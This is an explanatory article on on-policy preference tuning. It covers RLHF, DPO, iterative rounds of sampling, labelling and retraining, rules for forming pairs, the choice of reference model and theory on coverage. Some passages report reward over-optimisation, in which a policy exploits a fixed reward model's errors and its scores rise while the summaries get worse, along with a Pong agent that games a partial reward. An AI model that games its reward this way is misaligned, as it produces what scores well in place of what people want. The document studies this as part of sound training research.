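# On-policy preference data: sampling from the current model, labelling the samples and retraining in rounds

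## Preference tuning and the sources of its data

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that uses judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better to make responses of the better kind more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. It is widely used. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama among the models trained with it.

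The responses judged in preference tuning can come from people, other models, or the model being trained. Developers can collect all of them before training starts, or keep collecting new ones as the model changes.

### The language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response y, written π(y | x). Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the full response as the trajectory.

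After pretraining, a policy continues documents well but answers questions badly. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further tuning. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate good responses to a collection of prompts.

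Unlike imitation, a preference pair gives the model an example of what to avoid. Each pair has one prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology and a new date, while the rejected one suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. The labeller, which decides between the two, may be a person, another model or an automatic check.

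### Turning comparisons into a reward

Why ask for comparisons and not marks out of ten? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores early on and found that people could not give fine-grained ones consistently. Comparisons are easier to make, but they need a model that connects them to an underlying quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a number r, its reward, and sets

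P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher is preferred about 73 per cent of the time, rising to about 88 per cent for two units. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each response's reward with a random error and picks the response with the larger total. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

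A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from the supervised model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over pairs in which a is the chosen response and b the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant β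 sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

### Direct preference optimization

The procedure just described, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a separate reward model and a training loop that samples constantly from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the penalised objective: the ideal policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation round and the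 reward becomes

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ) ).

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, both relative to the reference model. The effect is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly and weak on pairs that it already separates well.

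The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's gives the same loss as halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth, because both changes quadruple the ratio between them. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that appear in no pair. How much harm this does is unclear, but Lambert offers it as one reason why methods that sample during training can outperform plain DPO.

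Reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training and depends on a reward model that can score them sensibly. DPO in its basic form generates no responses during training and learns from those already in its dataset, wherever they came from. This makes it simpler and means it takes less compute, but it gets fresh samples only if someone adds them.

### On-policy, online and batched

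Writers on preference tuning often run three separate matters together.

Preference data are *on-policy* if the responses come from the model being trained, and *off-policy* if they come from people, other models or a much older copy of the model. The boundary is slightly imprecise. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to select for training, describes online collection as drawing on "the current (or a recent) policy".

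Preference tuning is *online* if new labels arrive during training and *offline* if all the labels exist beforehand. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from the question of where the data comes from.

The *batched or continuous* distinction applies only to online collection. In batched rounds, developers collect a large set of labels, train on it, and then collect more. In continuous updating, each label is for a response from an almost up-to-date policy.

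Published papers do not use these terms consistently. Winata and colleagues first sort methods into online and offline, and apply the on-policy label only within the online group. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", although they repeatedly sampled from newer models, sent the samples out for labelling and retrained. In the terms used here, that is online collection in batched rounds. The choice of loss does not determine whether a method is online either. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that an offline algorithm such as DPO is in effect online if its data is continually refreshed.

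Data collected offline can be on-policy when training starts and stop being so later. In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates two responses per prompt, people label them, and the policy is then trained on this fixed dataset. The responses are on-policy at the first update because the policy and the reference model are still the same. After some thousands of updates, the responses are no longer on-policy because the policy has changed.

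In reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model, the policy always trains on fresh responses. The method is online if the reward model counts as the labeller, because it labels responses throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues call the same arrangement offline because the human judgements behind the reward model were all collected before training. Both descriptions are defensible, so it helps to specify whether the labeller is the reward model or a person.

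Some preference pairs are only half on-policy. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes pairing a response from the model in training with one from a stronger teacher model, on the assumption that the teacher's is always better. The model produces the rejected response itself, but it might rarely produce the chosen one unaided. The label is also assumed rather than based on a comparison of the two responses, and the assumption becomes less reliable as the student improves. The paper says it needs checking throughout training.

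Developers of open models differ in how much they use responses from the model being trained. According to Lambert, datasets from around the release of Tülu 3 in November 2024 suggested mixing some of these responses into a larger pool. A year later the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used none. They took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models produced them. These design decisions are not controlled comparisons, but they make it hard to argue that preference tuning fails outright without on-policy data.

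### One-shot collection and the mismatch it creates

One-shot collection means gathering and labelling all the preference pairs before training and never refreshing them. It is the simplest arrangement, and it lets people reuse datasets. Rafailov and colleagues expected most people to prefer existing public datasets to commissioning their own.

Training changes the model but not the preference data. Suppose the model in the earlier example starts out curt, and the pairs teach it to apologise. It may then apologise at too great a length, taking three paragraphs. No pair in the dataset compares a short apology with a long one, because the old model never wrote either, so the labels can't correct the new fault. *SAIL* (2026) describes the same growing divergence between a model's current behaviour and its static training data in image generators.

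When a reward model is used, the mismatch means that it has to score responses unlike any it trained on, and the policy can exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by optimising policies to different degrees against one fixed reward model and asking people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, quality fell while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives an example of an over-optimised summary about a man hoping to take up gymnastics, which begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

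The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to where the labels were informative, though a penalty strong enough to prevent all drift would also prevent most of the improvement. If the responses came from another model, there is a gap between the policy's outputs and the labelled data before the first update. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses so that the reference model more closely resembles the source of the data.

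### Where the practice came from

Labelling during training predates its use on language models. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used it with Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. While the policy acted and learned, people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model retrained on all comparisons so far. Requests for labels were most frequent at the start and became less frequent later.

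Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered, using synthetic labels computed from the true score. The variant that gathered all its labels at the beginning did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies repeated endlessly. The early clips had captured only part of what the game rewards. The researchers concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined" with learning rather than provided statically. This evidence comes from small networks starting from random behaviour, which change far more in training than a pretrained language model does, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

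Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the result depended on the task. They compared an online version, in which they retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy improved, with an offline version that used only samples from the original model. For continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, 5,000 labels gathered either way gave indistinguishable results, with human judges splitting 50 to 50 on one task and 48 to 52 on the other. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, judges preferred the online model on 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit.) They warned that training runs varied considerably and that they could not run many. In another comparison, the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the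 time. The summary results favour fresh data, but they are not strong evidence.

The team also disliked running labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning together, because it made the software fragile and the bugs hard to isolate. By the time they identified a careless labeller, that person's answers might already be in the reward model. They also noticed too late that labellers had been rewarding summaries that copied whole sentences, which are quick to check. They recommended a middle course of collecting a batch, training with the reward model frozen, sampling a new batch from the improved policy, and repeating.

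Stiennon and colleagues did roughly that in 2020, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Their batches mixed summaries from the current policy, earlier policies and Reddit users, and they did not choose these sources systematically. They trained each new reward model on every label collected so far, so the last one still used the 5,404 comparisons between human summaries and those of the first supervised model. The resulting summaries beat those of much larger supervised models, but the main comparisons did not test whether repeated collection helped, because they included no policy trained on the same number of labels collected all at once.

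Pairs of fresh samples from a single policy can be the hardest to label. In their records, the researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-trained policy, sampled with plenty of randomness. Agreement rose to about 80 per cent when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person.

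## One cycle of sampling, labelling and retraining

Each round of on-policy preference tuning collects labelled responses from the current policy and trains a new policy on them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give the barest version: draw prompts, sample two responses to each, ask the labeller which is better, run DPO on the pairs and repeat with the new policy. Working recipes follow the same outline with more choices along the way:

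1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the labeller compare or score them.
4. Form preference pairs, and drop the prompts that yield no usable pair.
5. Train on the pairs with DPO, or refit a reward model and run reinforcement learning against it.
6. Decide which pairs, which starting model and which reference model to use next, and go back to step 1.

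When the training step is DPO, researchers usually call the loop iterative DPO or online DPO.

### A three-response example

The example of the student with the late assignment can illustrate the whole cycle. Suppose the policy has only three possible responses to the student's question, and the KL weight β is 1.

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse: say that the student was busy | 0.90 | 0 |
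| Bare apology: apologise and leave it there | 0.09 | 1 |
| New-date reply: apologise and propose a new date | 0.01 | 3 |

A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the new-date reply to the excuse 95 per cent of the time, and to the bare apology 88 per cent of the time. But the policy writes the new-date reply only 1 per cent of the time. If developers sample two responses, the chance that exactly one is the new-date reply is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent, while the chance that both are the excuse is 81 per cent.

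### Drawing prompts and sampling responses

Some developers use new prompts in each round and others reuse the same ones. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a public recipe for tuning Llama 3 8B, used 60,000 prompts from existing datasets, with 20,000 new ones in each of three rounds. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the same 7,500 or so school mathematics problems in all four rounds. The researchers suspect that this limited the later rounds, since accuracy rose by 17.5 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 in the fourth. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a separate, fixed model to write new prompts by imitating a few examples.

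The main sampling settings are the number of responses to draw and the temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one makes the probabilities more even. If each response in the example were a single token, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the new-date reply's probability from 1 per cent to 0.16 per cent, and a temperature of 1.3 would raise it to 2.6 per cent. Strictly speaking, only samples at temperature 1 come from the policy, but researchers count the others as on-policy too.

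Yuan and colleagues drew four responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Dong and colleagues drew half of their responses at 1.0 and half at 0.7 to get more variety. Their paper gives the number of responses per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another. Pang and colleagues drew 30 solutions to each problem, at 0.8 for two rounds and then at 1.3. They raised the temperature because the model was by then solving most of the problems, and they hoped still to get enough wrong answers to pair with the right ones.

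Drawing more responses raises the chance of getting a rare good one. The new-date reply appears at least once in 8 per cent of batches of eight and in 26 per cent of batches of thirty. This matters because DPO cannot directly promote a response that is missing from the data, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows. In a real network, responses share parameters, so training on bare apologies might also make the new-date reply more likely, but only as a side effect.

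### Kinds of labeller

People can judge any quality they can recognise in a text, including the tact that matters in the email example, but they are slow and expensive. Dong and colleagues thought open-source groups could not feasibly collect new human labels in every round, so they trained a model on existing comparisons to do the labelling instead.

That model can take two forms. A reward model scores each response separately, while a pairwise preference model takes two responses and gives the probability that one is better. Dong and colleagues trained one of each from Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared them with the same Llama model, prompted to judge responses but given no extra training. They tested all three on RewardBench, which measures how often a labeller ranks the better of two responses higher, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

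| Labeller | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 93.6% | 44.3% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Reward model | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 94.7% |

The pairwise model was clearly better at reasoning, but they used the reward model. Ranking eight responses takes eight scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. Scores are also easier to correct. The policy had become long-winded in early experiments, and with a reward model they could subtract a length penalty from the score. Reward models often favour longer responses. Scores from UltraRM-13B, another public reward model, had an average correlation of 0.19 with response length, compared with 0.06 for their own model.

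The poor score on hard chat comes from a small 2024 model and is weak evidence about stronger judges. In online AI feedback, a method covered in the survey by Winata and colleagues, the policy writes two responses, a different language model picks the better one, and DPO then updates the policy on that preference. Developers don't have to train a reward model, and they can change the labelling criteria by rewriting the judge's instructions.

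A rubric makes the judgement more specific by splitting it into separate criteria. For the email, one criterion might be whether the response proposes a new date. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rubrics for visual tasks and gives full, partial or no credit on each criterion.

The policy can also label its own responses. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 1,630 example evaluations that agreed with human rankings. They then prompted it to give each of its responses up to five points, beginning with one for relevance and ending with one for an expert, well-tailored answer. Scores varied between attempts, so they averaged three. After retraining, the model improved at most kinds of request but not at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests that the method mainly helped it use its existing knowledge.

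For mathematics, a rule-based checker can compare the final answer with a known one. Pang and colleagues required an exact match. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a program that recognises 2/4 and 0.5 as the same number. They removed proofs from their training problems because matching answers can't verify them. They also removed multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right option without any useful reasoning. The problems they kept have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a solution with faulty steps still counts as correct if its final number is right. A checker like this could not rank the three replies to the professor.

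The policy learns the labeller's preferences, whether the labeller is a person or a model. Kim and colleagues assume in their analysis that labels follow the true rewards exactly, and point out that otherwise the policy will converge to whatever the labeller prefers.

### Forming the pairs

The simplest rule is to pair two random samples. In the example, the two responses are identical 82 per cent of the time, and those pairs have to be thrown away.

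A more common rule is to draw several responses and pair the best with the worst. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes this as drawing the chosen response from a "best-of-n" policy and the rejected one from a "worst-of-n" policy. With eight samples, 43 per cent of batches contain only the excuse and yield no pair. Another 49 per cent pair the bare apology with the excuse, and the remaining 8 per cent have the new-date reply as the chosen response.

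Splitting the same eight samples into four random pairs would also produce a comparison involving the new-date reply about 8 per cent of the time. Choosing the best and worst therefore doesn't find more good responses for a given amount of sampling, but it removes the duplicates and leaves one clear comparison per prompt.

It also changes what DPO learns. With random pairs and a Bradley-Terry labeller, the new-date reply loses to the excuse about 5 per cent of the time, and the frequency of these losses determines how large a reward gap DPO infers. When a reward model picks the best and worst of a batch, the new-date reply never loses. Pan and colleagues show what follows. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

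π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x))^(1/β),

where π_chosen and π_rejected are the frequencies with which a response appears on each side, and ∝ means "proportional to". A response that never appears on the rejected side has an infinite ratio. The loss then keeps falling as the policy moves towards that response, and in practice training ends only because the developers stop it.

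This may help explain a result from Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, paired the best with the worst, and trained four models based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The extra samples did not steadily improve the results and often made them worse. They measured this with the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model.

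They then fixed the number of samples at 200 and tried 21 rules for choosing pairs, based on the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. In most cases, the best rule was to pair a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2 per cent, about three points more than pairing the extremes. Pairs with similar rewards did much worse. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above, the win rate was 34.6 per cent. Pairing the extremes produced the lowest training loss of the rules they plotted, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

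For the chosen response, they recommend taking the best of as many samples as practical, and for the rejected response, the worst of only five. They treat the worst of five as approximating a reward two standard deviations below the mean. This is a loose approximation, since the lowest of five normally distributed rewards averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The rule worked in their tests, but the exact position of the rejected response may matter less than avoiding the extreme low end.

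Pan and colleagues also found that the rejected response matters less than the chosen one. They sorted the responses to each prompt, many of them from other models, into five grades. When the chosen response was the best one, changing the rejected response from the worst grade to the second best lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 36.5 to 33.6 per cent. When the rejected response was the worst one, changing the chosen response from the second-lowest grade to the best raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. The 2.9-point drop from changing the rejected response is about the size of the gain that Xiao and colleagues got from a better rejected response, so the two studies differ mainly in emphasis.

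Sampling only the rejected response from the current policy, with the chosen response fixed in advance, adds little. Pan and colleagues show that for small β this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their experiments the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 per cent on one dataset and 19.0 and 18.7 per cent on another.

A checker labels each sample only as right or wrong, so there is no best or worst sample to pair. Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct solution with a random incorrect one and skip any problem where all the samples are right or all are wrong. This removed roughly half of their mathematics problems from each batch. Pang and colleagues form ten pairs per problem and add the human-written solution to the correct set so that it is never empty. This keeps the hardest problems in the data, but they still have to drop problems the model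 always gets right, which become more common as the model improves.

Ties cause the same loss of data with other labellers. Yuan and colleagues discard pairs with equal scores, and Dong and colleagues discard pairs of identical responses. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* sets stricter conditions. The chosen response must meet a basic standard of correctness, the rejected one must have definite flaws, and the gap between them must exceed a minimum. The paper also uses each response at most twice. Other rules favour pairs that the labeller or the policy is uncertain about.

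### Updating the policy

In most of these recipes the update is ordinary DPO on the new pairs. Pang and colleagues add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen | x) / (length of the chosen response).

They set α to 1. On the same first-round pairs, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 73.1 per cent with this term and 61.8 per cent without it. Plain DPO had the side effect that Lambert describes, lowering the probability of the correct solutions even as their margin over the incorrect ones grew, and the added term prevented this.

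When developers use reinforcement learning, they instead refit the reward model and optimise the policy against it, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Each batch of labels then guides training on far more samples than the labeller saw.

When the labeller gives scores, recording only which response won throws away the size of the gap. Kim and colleagues describe a family of methods that keep it. One of them, REBEL, minimises the square of

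β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ) − ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ).

In the email example, one comparison of the new-date reply with the excuse gives a target of exactly 3. DPO would need dozens of noisy wins and losses to estimate the same number. This advantage disappears if the scores are wrong.

Suppose the new policy in the example exactly solves the penalised objective. Since β is 1, each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by e^r. The multipliers are 1 for the excuse, 2.72 for the bare apology and 20.1 for the new-date reply, so the products are 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201. Dividing these by their sum, 1.346, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15.

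The excuse is still the most likely response, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. But the new-date reply is now fifteen times as likely as before. If the developers sample two responses from this policy, the chance of comparing the new-date reply with something else is about 25 per cent, up from 2 per cent. The next batch of labels will therefore provide far more information about the best response than the first batch did.

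### What carries over to the next round

The next round of training can use only the new pairs or all the pairs collected so far. Dong and colleagues train on all of them, including any dataset that existed before the first round. Pang and colleagues train only on the latest pairs. Reusing old pairs requires no new labelling, but the current policy may no longer generate the responses in them.

Each round of training can also start from either the original model or the latest one. Restarting from the original means relearning everything from the accumulated pairs. Continuing from the latest model is quicker, and Dong and colleagues report that it halved their training time without hurting performance, but it can let quirks build up. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then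 repeatedly trained them with DPO to prefer their own latest outputs to those of the original model. The trait could grow from round to round when training continued from the latest model, and mostly did not when it restarted from the original. However, the reference model was always the one that training started from, so the comparison changed both the starting point and the reference model.

A round can also be as short as one training update. Lanchantin and colleagues define a synchronisation interval, s, as the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the samples. With s = 1, every update uses responses from the latest policy. With an infinite s, the generating model never changes, as in offline DPO. They also tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100.

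The last round may not produce the best model, so Dong and colleagues used a validation set to choose among the policies from all rounds. To decide when to stop training within a round, Yuan and colleagues saved the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare the saved model's answers with those from the previous save.

### Fixing or updating the reference model

The remaining choice is which model to use as the reference, and it has the largest consequences in theory. If the original model stays the reference, a second ideal update in the email example changes nothing. The ideal policy depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β, which are all the same as before, so the probabilities are again 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15.

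A second round helps because real updates work from a limited number of labels. Among 100 random pairs from the original policy, only about two compare the new-date reply with another response. If the reply wins both, any large reward fits the data. If it wins one and loses one, it looks no better than its rivals. If the first update worked roughly as intended, a second batch of 100 would contain about 25 such comparisons, enough to estimate the reply's reward much more accurately. With a fixed reference, later rounds bring the policy closer to the same target.

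Using the previous round's policy as the reference moves the target. Kim and colleagues derive the effect in a few lines. If every update is ideal, then

π₁ ∝ π₀ × e^(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ × e^(r/β) ∝ π₀ × e^(2r/β)

and after K rounds

π_K ∝ π₀ × e^(Kr/β).

Here π₀ is the original model. Each round applies the rewards again, so K rounds have the same effect as one round with the KL weight divided by K. In the example, two rounds with β = 1 give the same result as one round with β = 0.5.

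| Policy | Excuse | Bare apology | New-date reply | Random pairs comparing the new-date reply with another response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2% |
| After one update | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 25% |
| After two, original reference | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 25% |
| After two, previous policy as reference | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 40% |
| After three, previous policy as reference | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 6% |

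As K grows, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward. By the third update, almost every sample is the new-date reply, so useful comparisons are scarce again.

Kim and colleagues regard this collapse as a flaw. The collapsed policy earns the highest average reward, but it no longer reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another. Some students might have good reason to send a bare apology, and the final policy would almost never suggest one. Compounding also magnifies the labeller's mistakes. If a reward model overrates a response by one point, the odds of sampling that response rather than a correctly rated one are too high by a factor of 2.7 after one round and about 20 after three.

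The objection is weaker when a checker provides the labels. All correct solutions then have the same reward, so repeated updates push the probability of wrong solutions toward zero without changing the relative odds of the correct ones. Pang and colleagues, who work with checked answers, do use the previous model as the reference. Real training also stops short of the ideal update, so the collapse should be slower than in the table.

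Sampling fresh responses does not determine which model to use as the reference, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out, and practice varies. The Chinese company Moonshot uses the current policy as the reference when training its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. Dong and colleagues keep the original model, as does *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Lanchantin and colleagues use both arrangements, sometimes updating the reference whenever they refresh the generating model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) blends the current policy with earlier ones to make the next reference model.

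Kim and colleagues offer another way to use the latest policy as the reference without compounding. Before each update, they subtract from every reward the part that the policy has already absorbed:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − c × log( π_k(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π_k is the current policy and c controls the size of the correction. With c equal to β, the result is the same as keeping the original reference, provided that each update is exact. After one ideal update in the email example, the corrected reward is about 0.30 for all three responses. None has an advantage over the others, so a second update leaves the policy where it is.

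## What theory shows about sampling from the current model

In the email example, one ideal update raised the share of pairs involving the best reply from 2 per cent to 25 per cent. Theorists study this effect through coverage, which is how well the sampling model's responses include the kinds of response the ideal policy would give. Their proofs relate coverage to the number of labels training needs. The proofs use simplified language models, so they are more useful for explaining why fresh samples can help than for predicting how much they will help.

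### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure compares the two policies' probabilities for each response and takes the largest ratio:

max over y of π*(y | x) / π(y | x),

where π* is the ideal policy and π is the policy that supplies the samples. In the email example this is 15, because the ideal policy writes the new-date reply 15 per cent of the time and the original policy 1 per cent. The ratio is 1 if the policies are identical.

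For long texts, the ratio can be very large, because small differences in token probabilities multiply. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite training runs at Anthropic in which the average ratio between the tuned and starting models exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma chat model. DPO often works on fixed datasets, even though these numbers, taken literally, imply that learning from a fixed dataset would be hopeless. Ratios over whole responses probably overstate the problem, since a model can learn the same thing from two emails with different wording.

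Kim and colleagues use a measure that allows for this. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, φ(x, y), and measure how much those features vary among a policy's samples. Suppose the only feature is whether an email proposes a new date. If a policy proposes one with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two samples differ on the feature. With this one feature, coverage is the ideal policy's variance divided by the sampling policy's. Coverage is about 13 for the original policy in the email example, so the ideal policy would produce a useful comparison about 13 times as often.

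With many features, the variance becomes a covariance matrix V. The coverage number is the smallest C for which

V(π*) ≤ C × V(π)

in every direction of feature space. A large C means that the ideal policy varies in some way that the sampling policy hardly ever does, so the labels contain little information about it.

### How many labels each method needs

Kim and colleagues study policies of the form

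π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(θ·φ(x, y)),

where π₀ is the starting model and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. Training has to find the ideal weights, θ*. Three quantities determine how hard this is:

- ε is the error allowed in the final weights, measured as a distance from θ*.
- R is the radius of the search. The starting model has all its weights at zero, and θ* lies within R of it.
- C is the worst coverage number of any policy within R of the ideal one. It can be as high as e^(2R), though it may be much smaller.

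They prove that any method restricted to pairs from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case. On-policy DPO, which samples a new batch from each updated policy, needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε). Here are the two formulas with C = 1,000 and R = 5:

| Error allowed (ε) | Pairs from the starting model only | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
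| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 250,000 |

These numbers show only scaling. They leave out constants, logarithmic factors and a dependence on the number of features, any of which could be large. On scaling alone, repeated sampling has no advantage if a rough answer is enough, but at an error of 0.1 it needs about one twenty-fifth as many labels.

Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential because C is multiplied by 1/ε² in the off-policy formula and only by a logarithm in the on-policy one. But the on-policy total also contains R²/ε², which is the largest term when ε is small. Both totals then grow at the same rate as ε shrinks, and the saving levels off at a factor of C/R², or 40 in this example. The saving is still large if the starting model has poor coverage, but there is little to gain if C is close to R².

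### Why each batch improves the next

The proof follows the distance between the current weights and the ideal ones. If that distance is r and the next batch has n labels, the distance after the update is at most proportional to

√( C(r) / n ),

where C(r) is the worst coverage number within distance r of the ideal policy. As r shrinks, so does C(r), and the same number of labels gives a more accurate update.

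Suppose that C(r) is 1,000 at a distance of 5 and about 4 at a distance of 1, and ignore the constants. A first batch of 1,000 labels brings the distance down from 5 to 1. A second batch of 1,000 brings it down to √(4/1,000), or about 0.06. Reaching 0.06 with samples from the starting model alone would take about 250,000 labels, because C would stay at 1,000 throughout. (This total is lower than the one in the table because the sketch drops a factor of R² and assumes that coverage improves quickly.)

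The same reasoning suggests that if coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches its target, only the first and last batches of labels need to be large. The first needs many labels because the samples are poor, and the last because the remaining error is small and hard to measure. With this schedule, the number of rounds no longer depends on ε.

Adding samples reduces error faster when labellers give scores instead of only picking the better response. When DPO learns from wins and losses, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Kim and colleagues prove that methods which fit the differences between scores need only about twice as many, as long as the scores are accurate.

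### What the theorem assumes

The labels have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a single reward. Groups of people can break this rule even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. On-policy DPO then has no reward-based ideal policy to approach. Ye and colleagues instead aim for a policy that no other policy would beat on average, after allowing for the KL penalty, and prove separate guarantees for finding one.

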